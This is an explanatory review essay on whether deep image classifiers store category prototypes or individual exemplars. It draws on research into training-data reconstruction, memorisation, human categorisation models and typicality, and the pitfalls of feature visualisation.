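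The equation must hold for each weight separately. A network of this size has about 4.1 million weights, while 500 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels contain only about 1.5 million numbers, so there are more equations than unknowns. Haim and colleagues started with 1,000 images of random noise and adjusted them, together with $\lambda_i$, to make the two sides of the equation as close as possible. They also penalised pixel values outside the normal range.

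Many such searches recovered dozens of the training photographs, with some added noise. These were recognisable as particular photographs, whereas searching for images that produce an extreme output gave only blurry representatives of each class. The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts. Reconstruction became harder as the training set grew and worked much better if the first layer's weights had started out unusually small.

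*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes, and to ordinary starting weights if training penalized large weights. But *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that such methods have worked only for training sets of up to a few thousand images and mostly for simple networks. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) found that reconstructions improved with network width in tests with 100 training examples.

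Later work also found a weakness in the argument from counting equations. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that many different sets of images can satisfy the equation equally well. Suppose two training images have the same label and activate the same hidden units. Within that group of units, $\nabla f$ changes linearly with the image, so

$$\lambda_1 \nabla f(x_1) + \lambda_2 \nabla f(x_2) = (\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\,\nabla f\!\left(\frac{\lambda_1 x_1+\lambda_2 x_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}\right)$$

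Replacing the two images with their weighted average therefore keeps the equation true. Replacing a training image with two images on either side of it can also keep the equation true. If the training images leave some direction of the input space unused, the false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones.

Refael and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. They trained a network on 500 artificial examples and started searches at various distances from them. All the searches satisfied the equation about equally well, but those that started farther from the training examples also ended farther from them. They then shifted the pixel values of CIFAR photographs by a constant before training, so that an attacker would not know the correct range. The resulting reconstructions looked like averages of several training images. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) also states that, without strong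 prior knowledge, nothing guarantees that the recovered examples are the real ones.

The weights alone thus aren't always enough to tell whether a network trained on two images or on their average, as with the linear classifier whose weights were (8,0). But Haim and colleagues recovered details of particular photographs with little prior knowledge beyond the normal range of pixel values. Their small networks did preserve individual examples in a blended form. Researchers have yet to show this for large classifiers trained on millions of photographs.

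### Data points or general features

Whether a network represents individual examples may depend on how many it trains on. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, examined this at the AI company Anthropic, using a network small enough to draw. Its inputs were lists of 10,000 numbers, which they call features. Each feature had a 0.1% chance of being above zero, so a typical example had about ten active features. The network had to compress each list into two hidden numbers and then reproduce the list from them:

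$$h = Wx \qquad\quad x' = \max(0,\; W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each hidden vector has only two numbers, too few to represent 10,000 features, so the network lost most of the information. Henighan and colleagues could plot what remained because each vector is a point on a plane.

When the training set was small, the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example, while the features had no regular arrangement. With about 5,000 examples or more, five of the features formed a pentagon, the network mostly did not represent the rest, and individual examples no longer had their own corners. At sizes in between, the error on new examples rose before it fell again.

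Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the study and found the same regimes, though the general features appeared only at about 20,000 examples. Jermyn also varied how rare the features were and found that the network learned general features once each had occurred roughly ten times. In another test, one of the 30,000 training examples appeared five times. The network used one corner of the pentagon for that example and the other four for general features, so a network can represent both at once. *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, by Marius Hobbhahn, also replicates many of the findings, with a tenth as many features.

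This network clearly goes from storing examples to storing general features. These features are components that many examples share, not prototypes, which are averages of whole examples. The network also had no classes to learn. Henighan and colleagues expect their account of memorisation to be too simple for real networks.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar change in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences from a fixed number of random sources. Networks trained on few sources learned those particular sources, while networks trained on many learned a method that also worked for new ones. With an intermediate number, a network could first learn the general method and later rely on its training sources. Smith and Minda reported that people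 similarly moved from prototypes to memorised exemplars with practice.

### Exemplars against rules

Machine-learning researchers also use "exemplar-based" to mean the opposite of "rule-based", which is a different contrast from the one between exemplars and prototypes. In one version of the test in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta et al., 2021), the learner sees a red circle labelled "dax" and a blue square with another label. It then has to label a red square, which matches one example in colour and the other in shape. A learner that compares whole examples has no reason to prefer either label.

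Adding a blue circle with the second label helps distinguish learners that look for a rule from learners that compare examples. Circles now appear under both labels, so a learner looking for a rule should conclude that colour determines the label and call the red square a dax, as people usually do. The blue circle has nothing in common with the red square, so it hardly affects a learner that compares examples.

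The models from psychology do not correspond exactly to these two outcomes. The table gives the probability of "dax" for the red square after all three training examples, assuming each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2.

| Model | Probability of "dax" |
|---|---|
| Exemplar model, equal attention | 0.45 |
| Exemplar model that ignores shape | 0.71 |
| Prototype model, equal attention | 0.69 |

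The prototype model favours "dax" because the red square differs from the red circle by only one mismatch. It differs from the average of the blue square and the blue circle by one and a half, since that average is halfway between the two shapes. An exemplar model can also give the rule-like answer if it has learned to attend to colour, as ALCOVE can. A network that gives this answer could therefore store rules, prototypes or exemplars.

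*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether transformers generalise by rules or by comparison with examples. A transformer can use what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, or examples in its current input. On artificial stimuli, the networks relied more on rules when generalising from their weights, and largely on comparison with the examples when generalising from the input. But transformers trained on ordinary language also used rules to generalise from examples in the input, and larger models did so more.

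This is some evidence against the idea that networks generalise from their weights mainly by comparing new inputs with remembered examples. But it comes from transformers given simple stimuli, so we can infer little from it about how an image classifier treats an unusual photograph.

### Are common cases averaged and rare ones kept singly?

Networks may average over the common cases in a class and store the rare ones individually, which would reconcile the evidence. In 2019, Vitaly Feldman gave a theoretical argument for why they would store the rare ones. If some kinds of image in a class are so rare that the training set contains only one example of each, a learner can classify new images of those kinds only if it memorises the single examples. It cannot distinguish such an example from a mislabelled image, so it has to memorise both to achieve the best accuracy. The argument assumes that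 wrong labels are uncommon, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) explains.

Feldman and Zhang's experiments support this. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Networks trained without them lost about 3.4 percentage points of test accuracy, compared with 2.6 points for networks trained without the same number of randomly chosen images. The highly memorised images were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled examples, as Feldman's theory predicts.

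Becker and colleagues tested the idea more directly by suppressing memorisation. They penalised the network whenever the extra layer could predict an image's random label from its features. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 images, while the effect on larger classes was mixed. On the full ImageNet, which has plenty of images for every class, the penalty raised test accuracy from about 67.0% to 68.5%. It did not raise accuracy when the network trained on a small part of ImageNet.

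The penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100. The drop was smaller on a version of the dataset without near-copies of training images in the test set, so these near-copies account for part of it.

Memorising a rare case may also help with images unlike any in the training set. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove that a linear model can combine memorised rare features to make correct predictions on a new example with two rare features that never appeared together in training. They found the same in neural networks on simple data, though the effect depended on the network's design. In such cases the network reuses part of an example, whereas the GCM compares whole items.

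*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues that how atypical an example is matters, not merely how infrequent it is. An oddly written 3 is rare in this sense even though the digit 3 is common. Frequent examples can be memorised too. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) notes that repetition of the same text is a well-established cause of memorisation in language models, and the repeated example in Jermyn's version of the toy network is similar. A network has reason to average when it sees many *different* examples of a kind, but not when it sees one example many times.

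How well separated the categories are also matters. In *Development of Prototype Abstraction and Exemplar Memorization*, Baetu and Shultz (2010) trained 600 small networks to reproduce examples of four categories, each described by ten two-valued features. They counted lower error on examples near the prototype as a prototype effect, and lower error on trained than on new examples as an exemplar effect. The same networks showed both effects. The exemplar effect was stronger for examples far from the prototype when the categories were easy or intermediate, as the reconciliation predicts, but stronger for examples near the prototype when the categories were difficult and overlapping. The result for difficult categories is hard to interpret because their "far" examples differed from the prototype on eight of ten features, which made them closer to the prototype's opposite than to the prototype.

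The claim that networks merely average the common cases is the weakest part of the reconciliation. Becker and colleagues measured how often the extra layer got each CIFAR-100 image's random label right, averaged over 50 training runs. These values formed a single bell-shaped distribution, whereas Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores form two clusters. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.08, although each image's value was stable when Becker and colleagues estimated it again. The features thus identified ordinary images about as well as unusual ones. But a network can classify an ordinary image correctly without having trained on it, because the other images in its class are enough, while it may need to have seen an unusual image, or one very like it, to classify it correctly.

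## Testing both models on photographs with network features

Multidimensional scaling requires people to rate pairs of stimuli, so it suits small sets. A set of 10,000 photographs has about 50 million pairs. Researchers can avoid collecting these ratings by passing each photograph through a trained classifier and using the last-layer features as the photograph's position in psychological space. They then fit prototype and exemplar models to people's choices, as they would with coordinates from ratings.

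Testing the models with network features works only if distances between the images' features roughly match the differences people perceive. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, checked this against people's similarity ratings for six sets of 120 images. According to *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*, by Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, the features captured about half of the explainable variance in five of the six sets. They missed some groupings that people make, such as primates against other animals. Giving each feature its own weight does the same job as the attention weights in prototype and exemplar models. Fitting these weights to the ratings recovered nearly all the remaining explainable variance in most sets.

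### Half a million judgments

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, applied the method to the 10,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 in each of ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. About 2,570 people each sorted 200 photographs, producing 511,400 judgments, about 51 per photograph. These judgments make up the CIFAR-10H data set.

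The models have to predict what share of people chose each class for a photograph. The photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels before enlargement, so some are ambiguous. But participants chose the official label 95% of the time and were unanimous on about a third of the photographs. Roughly 1,200 of the 10,000 photographs produced medium or high disagreement, and a comparison of models depends heavily on those.

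Battleday and colleagues tried five kinds of features:

- the raw pixels
- a hand-designed description of the edges in each part of the image
- features from BiGAN, a network that learned to generate images without any class labels
- last-layer features from AlexNet, an early deep classifier that got 82% of the test photographs right
- last-layer features from DenseNet, a later classifier that got 93% right

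They combined each with several versions of the prototype and exemplar models. The last column of the table gives the number of parameters that each version would have to fit to people's choices in a 300-dimensional space.

| Model | Compares a photograph with | Weights on the dimensions | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic prototype | Average of each class | All equal | 1 |
| Linear prototype | Average of each class | One set for all classes | 301 |
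| Quadratic prototype | Average of each class | A separate set for each class | 3,001 |
| Exemplar, no attention | 1,000 members of each class | All equal | 2 |
| Exemplar, with attention | 1,000 members of each class | One set for all classes | 302 |

The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. Every model predicted people's choices well with AlexNet or DenseNet features and poorly with the other three kinds. BiGAN, one of those three, has the same sort of layers as AlexNet and DenseNet, so the classifiers' advantage seems to come from training on labels. Those were the same ten labels that participants had to choose from.

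With DenseNet features, the Quadratic prototype model and the exemplar model also predicted people's answers better than the network's own class probabilities did. The gain came from the ambiguous photographs. On one measure, how often a model correctly predicted people's second most common answer, the best prototype model beat the network by 3% and the exemplar model by 2%.

### From "outperform" to "comparably"

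That 2% margin is small, and earlier reports of the finding differ. *Using features from deep neural networks to model human categorization* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2018) reported that both prototype and exemplar models were among the successful ones. *Modeling human categorization of natural images using deep feature representations*, an abstract based on more than 300,000 judgments, reported that a prototype model did best overall, but that an exemplar model did best with the network's most abstract features. The 2019 preprint of the full study concluded that prototype models outperform exemplar models. The published 2020 paper, which is the version to cite, concludes only that prototype models "can perform comparably".

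Even a tie is surprising, because decades of laboratory studies mostly favoured exemplar models. Battleday and colleagues suspected that the number of dimensions explained the difference, and tested this with artificial categories. When each category consisted of two separate clusters and the space had few dimensions, the exemplar model began to outperform the prototype model as the number of training items grew. In spaces with many dimensions and plenty of training items, the two models did equally well.

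A short calculation shows why. Suppose that two categories each have two clusters, and that each coordinate of the four cluster centres is drawn independently from the same bell curve, with variance 1. In $D$ dimensions, the expected squared distance from a cluster centre to its own category's average is $D/2$, and to the other category's average it is $3D/2$. With two dimensions these are 1 and 3, and chance can easily reverse their order. With 300 dimensions they are 150 and 450, and a reversal is very unlikely, because the gap grows with $D$ while the chance variation grows only with its square root. The prototype model failed on the edible mushrooms because their average coincided with that of the poisonous ones, which would hardly ever happen by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

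As the dispute over Smith and Minda's results showed, an exemplar model with a low sensitivity $c$ and a high response power $\gamma$ can imitate a prototype model. With the squared distances that Battleday and colleagues used, the imitation can be very close, because

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2 = \lVert y-\mu\rVert^2 + V$$

where $y$ is the new photograph, $x_i$ are the $n$ members of a class, $\mu$ is their average and $V$ is their average squared distance from it. When $c$ is small, the summed similarity is close to $n\,e^{-c(\lVert y-\mu\rVert^2+V)}$. If the classes are equally spread out, $n$ and $V$ cancel, and what remains is a prototype model. An exemplar model with attention weights can therefore imitate the Linear prototype model, so a tie between them means little unless we also know the fitted value of $c$. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) makes a related point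 about learning, using simulations in which pure exemplar models mimic learners who form abstractions first.

The Quadratic model has about ten times as many fitted parameters as any exemplar model in the study. Battleday and colleagues guarded against overfitting by testing on held-out data, and penalizing extra parameters changed the results little. But they didn't try an exemplar model with separate weights for each class, because it would have taken too much computation. The best prototype model therefore had flexibility that the exemplar models lacked.

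### Features made for flat boundaries

A more basic problem is that training may have biased the comparison towards the prototype model. Training pushes the last-layer features towards an arrangement in which flat boundaries separate the classes, and the Linear prototype model also draws flat boundaries. If training continues to neural collapse, where the features of each class converge on their average, it favours prototypes even more.

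Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that prototype models also matched the exemplar model on raw pixels and hand-designed features, neither of which was trained to separate categories. This helps less than it seems to, because all the models predicted people's categorizations badly with those features, and two models can tie when the features carry too little information for either to predict well.

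Studies of rocks, by contrast, favor exemplar models. Nosofsky and colleagues found a clear advantage for exemplar models in a thirteen-dimensional space built from people's ratings. According to a review by Battleday and colleagues, Craig Sanders and Robert Nosofsky also trained a network to predict the ratings-based coordinates of rock photographs. An exemplar model using the predicted coordinates accounted very well for how people classified 120 new photographs, and better than it did with ordinary network features.

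The rock studies differ from CIFAR-10H in at least three ways that could explain the conflict: the space has far fewer dimensions, it comes from people's ratings, and participants had only just learned the categories. The last difference also affects which exemplars the model can use. In the rock experiments, the model's exemplars are the ones participants had studied. Nobody knows which cats a CIFAR-10H participant has seen, so the model uses 1,000 test photographs instead. An exemplar model might fit worse just because it has the wrong exemplars, while a prototype is an average and so is much less sensitive to which cats go into it.

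### Networks with prototypes or exemplars built in

Letting each model learn its own features is one way to avoid the problem of borrowed ones. Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020) did this in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*. They replaced the final linear step of two standard networks, ResNet and All-CNN, with a layer that holds $K$ points, called centres, for each class. The layer adds up an image's similarities to each class's centres. With $K = 1$ this is a prototype model. With $K = 5{,}000$, the number of training images per class, they call it an exemplar model. Values in between give a mixture model. They trained the centres and all the earlier layers together by gradient descent.

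The networks were trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, not on people's choices. Singh and colleagues then used cross-entropy to compare the networks' probabilities with the CIFAR-10H proportions. Lower values mean a closer match. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The prototype row is for the simplest version of the model, which weights all dimensions equally.

| Final step | ResNet accuracy | ResNet error against people | All-CNN accuracy | All-CNN error against people |
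|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear step | 90.3% | 0.88 | 92.3% | 0.78 |
| One centre per class | 90.3% | 0.72 | 92.3% | 0.55 |
| Mixture | 90.4% | 0.72 | 92.5% | 0.45 |
| 5,000 centres per class | 90.2% | 0.74 | 92.1% | 0.57 |

All three new designs predicted people's responses better than the ordinary networks did, with almost the same classification accuracy. When Singh and colleagues varied the number of centres in All-CNN, about 10 per class matched people's responses best and about 25 gave the highest accuracy. This is the best evidence from photographs for models between prototypes and exemplars. But the mixture did better than a single prototype only in All-CNN, and its row in the table gives the result for the best number of centres, a setting the other two designs don't have.

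Some of the gain over the ordinary networks may have little to do with categories, because a final step that only made the probabilities less extreme would also improve the score. Cross-entropy is much higher when a network is overconfident. If 60% of people call a photograph a dog and 40% a cat, a network that gives the same probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.67, while one that gives 99% and 1% has a cross-entropy of 1.85.

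The "exemplar" network also isn't exemplar-based in the psychologists' sense. Its centres start where the untrained network places the training images, but gradient descent then moves them freely, so they may no longer correspond to any image after training. In ALCOVE, the exemplar units stay at the training items and only the weights change.

### Predicting typicality

Class choices are a coarse measure, since people nearly always agree that a photograph of a dog shows a dog. They differ more over how good an example it is. In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (2015), Lake, Zaremba and colleagues asked thirty people to rate 16 new photographs in each of eight ImageNet classes, such as bananas, teapots and pillows, as examples of their class. They then compared the average ratings with the outputs of three classifiers.

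The three networks' rankings had average correlations of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.63 with people's rankings. Two halves of the human group correlated at 0.92, and an older computer-vision system with hand-designed features reached 0.28. The networks did well on bananas and badly on teapots, where the correlations were between 0.07 and 0.38. Some mismatches had obvious causes. For example, people ranked rectangular bed pillows above decorative ones, while one network did the reverse, probably because its training set contained few bed pillows.

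Lake and colleagues suggested treating the final weights for a class as its prototype, so that the class score measures an image's similarity to it. They also built prototypes by averaging the features of the 1,300 training images in a class at each layer of two networks, then measured how closely a new image's features pointed in the same direction as the average. At the top layer, this similarity predicted typicality exactly as well as the class scores had, but it did steadily worse at earlier layers.

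A class score is a dot product, so unlike closeness to an average, it has no peak, and an exaggerated example can outscore a central one. *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (2021) gives examples from two ImageNet classifiers of images that have the same class score but differ in how typical they look. Images looked less typical the farther they were from the class prototype. The experiments were qualitative, so they do not show how often this mismatch between score and typicality matters.

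Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, compared a prototype model, an exemplar model and a linear decision-boundary model, which works like a classifier's final step. They used existing data in which 30 to 33 people looked at five photographs from a category and picked the most and least typical. They kept 785 categories and took features from five vision transformers (transformers that process images), each trained on a different task. They tested all three models with each set of features.

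The best of the 15 combinations, a prototype model with features from an ImageNet classifier, predicted both picks correctly 15.3% of the time. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, since there are 20 possible pairs of picks. Predicting one person's picks from other people's succeeded 32.75% of the time. No combination was significantly better than all the rest. The decision-boundary models were clearly the best at classifying images but not at predicting typicality, which fits the point that class scores have no peak.

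Inbar and Golan also simulated people who followed each of the 15 combinations. Only the combination that had generated the simulated answers could predict them as well as the ceiling allowed. The models therefore make different predictions, and the lack of a winner is probably because the data were limited (one set of five photographs per category) and every model fails to predict much of what people do.

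In *What is the doggest dog?*, Filus and Domańska (2025) used three methods to find the most and least typical images of everyday categories according to 42 networks trained on ImageNet. The networks largely agreed with each other and with people. The study uses "prototype" as Rosch did, to mean a clear case of a category, and a network can have clear cases whether it stores averages, exemplars or neither.

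### Choosing examples to teach with

People don't always treat the most typical member of a category as the most useful one. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) showed 24 adults three families of imaginary creatures, each of which changed gradually from one extreme form to another. Every participant chose one creature to teach someone the family on some trials, and two or three on others. With one choice, they picked the midpoint most often (26.4% of the time). With two, they most often picked both extremes, and with three, both extremes and the midpoint.

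Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with four strategies, using features from a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The table gives the average error with the transformer's features.

| Strategy | Two examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the most typical members | 0.425 | 0.517 |
| Pick a set that leaves every member close to one of the examples | 0.117 | 0.033 |
| Pick members as different as possible | 0.180 | 0.039 |
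| Combine closeness and difference | 0.063 | 0.040 |

Picking the most typical members does badly because it selects two or three near-copies of the midpoint. A set that covers the family resembles the several centres per class that worked best for Singh and colleagues. But participants chose from creatures in front of them, so the study is about what they thought a learner needed. They could have made the same choices whatever their own memories contained.

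### From people to the network

The CIFAR-10H study tests models of how people classify photographs, so its results do not show whether deep networks classify by prototypes or exemplars. The network supplies only the coordinates, and its weights stay fixed while the prototype and exemplar models are fitted to human choices. The 1,000 exemplars of each class are test photographs that neither AlexNet nor DenseNet had trained on, so even if the exemplar model had predicted people's choices perfectly, that would not be evidence that the network stores its training images.

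If distance from the class averages predicts human uncertainty, then the network's last-layer features must place photographs that people find ambiguous somewhere between those averages. The earlier layers could produce this arrangement by detecting general features, by memorising individual images or by both.

A more direct test is to train a network on a few known items and see how it classifies new ones, as psychologists do with people. Van Maldegem, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) did this with dot patterns in *Replicating Posner & Keele (1968) with Standard Convolutional Neural Networks*. They took three networks already trained on ImageNet and taught them to sort twelve distorted patterns, four from each of three prototypes, until each network had made two passes through the patterns without an error. They repeated this for 20 combinations of prototypes.

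In the original experiment, people did about as well on the unseen prototypes as on the patterns they had trained on. In all three networks, accuracy differed significantly between the prototypes and the trained patterns. AlexNet and DenseNet classified the unseen prototypes better than other new patterns, but ResNet did no better on prototypes than on mildly distorted new patterns. Van Maldegem and colleagues suggest a combination of prototype and exemplar theories may explain the networks best.

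Explaining the results for AlexNet and DenseNet doesn't require prototypes, however. An exemplar model whose memories haven't yet decayed can also do best on the trained patterns, next best on the unseen prototypes and worst on other new patterns.

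## Do feature visualisations show stored exemplars?

Feature visualisation optimises an image to strongly activate a chosen part of a network. The resulting images often show several animals at once, or one kind of animal from several sides, and some include details as specific as a dog's leash. They can look like a jumble of remembered photographs, which suggests that the network stores individual training examples. Whether they support that conclusion depends on how the method produces them.

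### Climbing from noise

During training, the images stay fixed while gradient descent changes the weights. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe a version that researchers still use. They applied it to GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It has four steps:

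1. The researcher chooses an objective, which is the number to make as large as possible, such as the activity of one unit or the score of one class.
2. The image starts as random noise.
3. Backpropagation calculates how a slight change to each pixel would change the objective.
4. The program changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the objective, then returns to step 3. Olah and colleagues usually ran 2,560 rounds.

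A convolutional network applies the same unit at every position in the image, and these copies make up a channel. A visualisation can maximise the activity of one copy or of the whole channel, and Olah and colleagues mostly used the channel. When visualising classes, they got better images by maximising the class score than by maximising the class probability. The easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes.

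With nothing else to guide it, this procedure produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing. Researchers therefore add constraints. If $a(x)$ is the objective for image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty for unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, each step of size $\eta$ is

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

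The penalty often grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also some real edges. Another common constraint is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements get stronger. *SALVE* (2025) combines both with a penalty on large pixel values. A third constraint is to search only images that a second network, trained to generate photographs, can produce. The results look the most realistic, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which details come from the classifier and which from the generator.

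Olah and colleagues also adjusted the strengths of waves of different widths instead of individual pixels, which reduces fine-grained noise. A later method called MACO holds those strengths constant and changes only how the waves line up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to keep its images close to natural ones.

One run gives one image, so Olah and colleagues sometimes made several together and rewarded them for being different. For each image they calculated a table $G$ whose entry $G_{ij}$ adds up, over all positions, the product of channel $i$'s and channel $j$'s activity. The diversity term is

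$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b\neq a} \cos(G_a, G_b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are images in the set and $\cos$ measures how closely their tables match. Since $G$ adds up over positions, the term ignores where things are and pushes the images to differ in which features occur together. For a unit that responds to balls, this produced several types of ball. For another unit it produced cats, foxes and cars.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the channel activity of real images instead of maximising activity. It takes reference images, such as training photographs of a class, and records how active each channel is at each position. It sorts each channel's values from low to high, averages the sorted values over the reference images, and changes the new image until its own sorted values match those averages. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its average sorted values for real images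 are 0, 0, 1 and 5. An image covered in copies of the pattern that most activates the channel might have values of 4, 5, 5 and 5. Activity maximisation would reward that image, but *VITAL* penalises it because the mean squared mismatch is 14.25.

### From varied images to stored examples

The argument that such images reveal stored exemplars has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A feature visualisation shows what the unit or class score represents.
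2. Many visualisations show several specific instances, such as different animals or views.
3. If the network had stored a prototype, the image would show one central instance.
4. Therefore the network is at least partly exemplar-based.

No published work seems to make this argument in full. The closest is Andrew Jun Lee's essay *What Neural Networks Put Second*, in which Lee asks whether a neural network stores a memory of a dog at all, either as instances or as an average. Lee calls the answer "not obvious" and does not discuss feature visualisations. The argument is still worth testing because it is a natural reaction to the images and each premise sounds plausible.

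### Does the image show what the unit represents?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how they process photographs. One design adds a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Part of the circuit detects, with 99.49% accuracy, whether the input is a photograph or an image from the visualisation process. If it is a photograph, the circuit passes on the original unit's response. Otherwise, it passes on the response of a different unit of the designer's choosing. The visualisation can then show any picture, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet falls only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

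Geirhos and colleagues designed these networks to deceive, so the networks prove only that a visualisation can mislead. Their results for ordinary networks are more relevant to stored exemplars. In a standard ResNet-50, 156 channels (0.69%) stayed at zero for every image in the ImageNet training set, yet visualisations of these channels look much like those of the others. A channel that responds to no training image cannot help the network recognise one, so a detailed visualisation is not a sign that a channel stores an exemplar.

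Geirhos and colleagues also compared the activity that photographs of a class and the visualisation of that class produce in GoogLeNet. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, activity for the photographs was no more similar to activity for the visualisation than to activity for photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network can thus give a visualisation a high crocodile score while processing it differently from photographs of crocodiles.

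Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least guarantees nothing useful about its activation on other inputs. The input with the highest activation also does not show how many examples a unit stores. Suppose one unit responds only to images very like a particular photograph of a dog, while another responds just as strongly to that photograph and almost as strongly to 999 others. The photograph of the dog activates both units most, although the first stores one example and the second stores a thousand.

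This proof concerns guarantees, and an imperfect method may still be informative in practice. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this by showing people reference images for a GoogLeNet channel and asking which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With feature visualisations as references, ten participants were right 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With real photographs that strongly activated the channel, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster. In a second experiment with only one reference image per trial, accuracy was 65% with feature visualisations and 73% with photographs.

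*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the comparison to nine networks. Across more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, real photographs again helped people more than visualisations did. The task may favour real photographs somewhat, because the images people judge are also photographs.

Olah and colleagues had expected a different advantage from visualisations, that they would separate features that usually occur together. Photographs alone may not reveal whether dog eyes or dog fur activates a unit, but optimisation should draw only what activates it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested this by covering one part of a photograph with a square, then another. Participants judged which placement would change a unit's activity more. They were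 right 68% of the time with visualisations and 60% with no reference images, and visualisations did no better than simple alternatives.

These papers call the real photographs "natural exemplars", which could mislead a reader who knows the psychological term. Here the term refers to dataset images that strongly activate a unit, whether or not the network trained on them. Borowski and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet's validation set, which the network did not train on. So the fact that the photographs explain a unit well is not evidence that the unit stores photographs.

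The constraints also affect what appears in the image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network. The problem is worst for the kind of detail that suggests a stored exemplar. If a second network generates the image, a recognisable collar or background may come from that network's training photographs, and with *VITAL* it may come from the reference images.

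Even an accurate picture of one unit may reveal little about the network's categories. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that individual units don't represent the concepts that networks learn. For example, it would be odd to describe the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars as a store of exemplars, because no category includes all three.

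Researchers have begun to check their descriptions of features. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a feature using photographs that activate it strongly, others that activate it weakly, and images reconstructed after increasing or reducing the feature. It then tests the description by using it to predict which of two images activates the feature more. This test can show what a feature responds to, but not what the network has stored, because many different memories could produce the same response.

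So the first premise is partly true. Feature visualisations carry some information about what activates a unit, but less than real photographs do, and some of what they show comes from the visualisation method.

### Why one image contains several animals

Repetition arises because the channel objective averages activity over all the patches of an image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains that a convolutional network evaluates the same units hundreds of times per image, once for each overlapping patch. Suppose a channel has 14 by 14 positions, and a dog's snout raises its activity to 5 at eight of them and leaves the rest at zero. The average is 40/196, or about 0.20. Increasing the activity at those eight positions by half raises the average to 0.31, but drawing five more snouts raises it to 1.22.

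The channel in this example needs only one template of a snout. The six snouts come from applying that template at six places, so their number does not indicate how many dogs the network has stored. GoogLeNet and ResNet also average over positions just before their final linear layer, so repeating a feature across the image raises class scores in the same way.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes the same tendency in a version of AlexNet, which does not average in this way. A step that raises the ostrich score intensifies the ostriches already in the image and also draws fragments of new ones, often producing several ostrich heads without bodies. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the repetition by first making a blurry object in the middle and then updating the central pixels more than those at the edge. The network's weights were the same either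 way, so the number of ostriches depended on the procedure.

Olah and colleagues' alternative objective optimises for a single copy of the unit at one position, so it also doesn't reward repeating a pattern across the image. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* recommends looking at this version for the more complex units in the middle of GoogLeNet, some of which respond to dogs on leashes.

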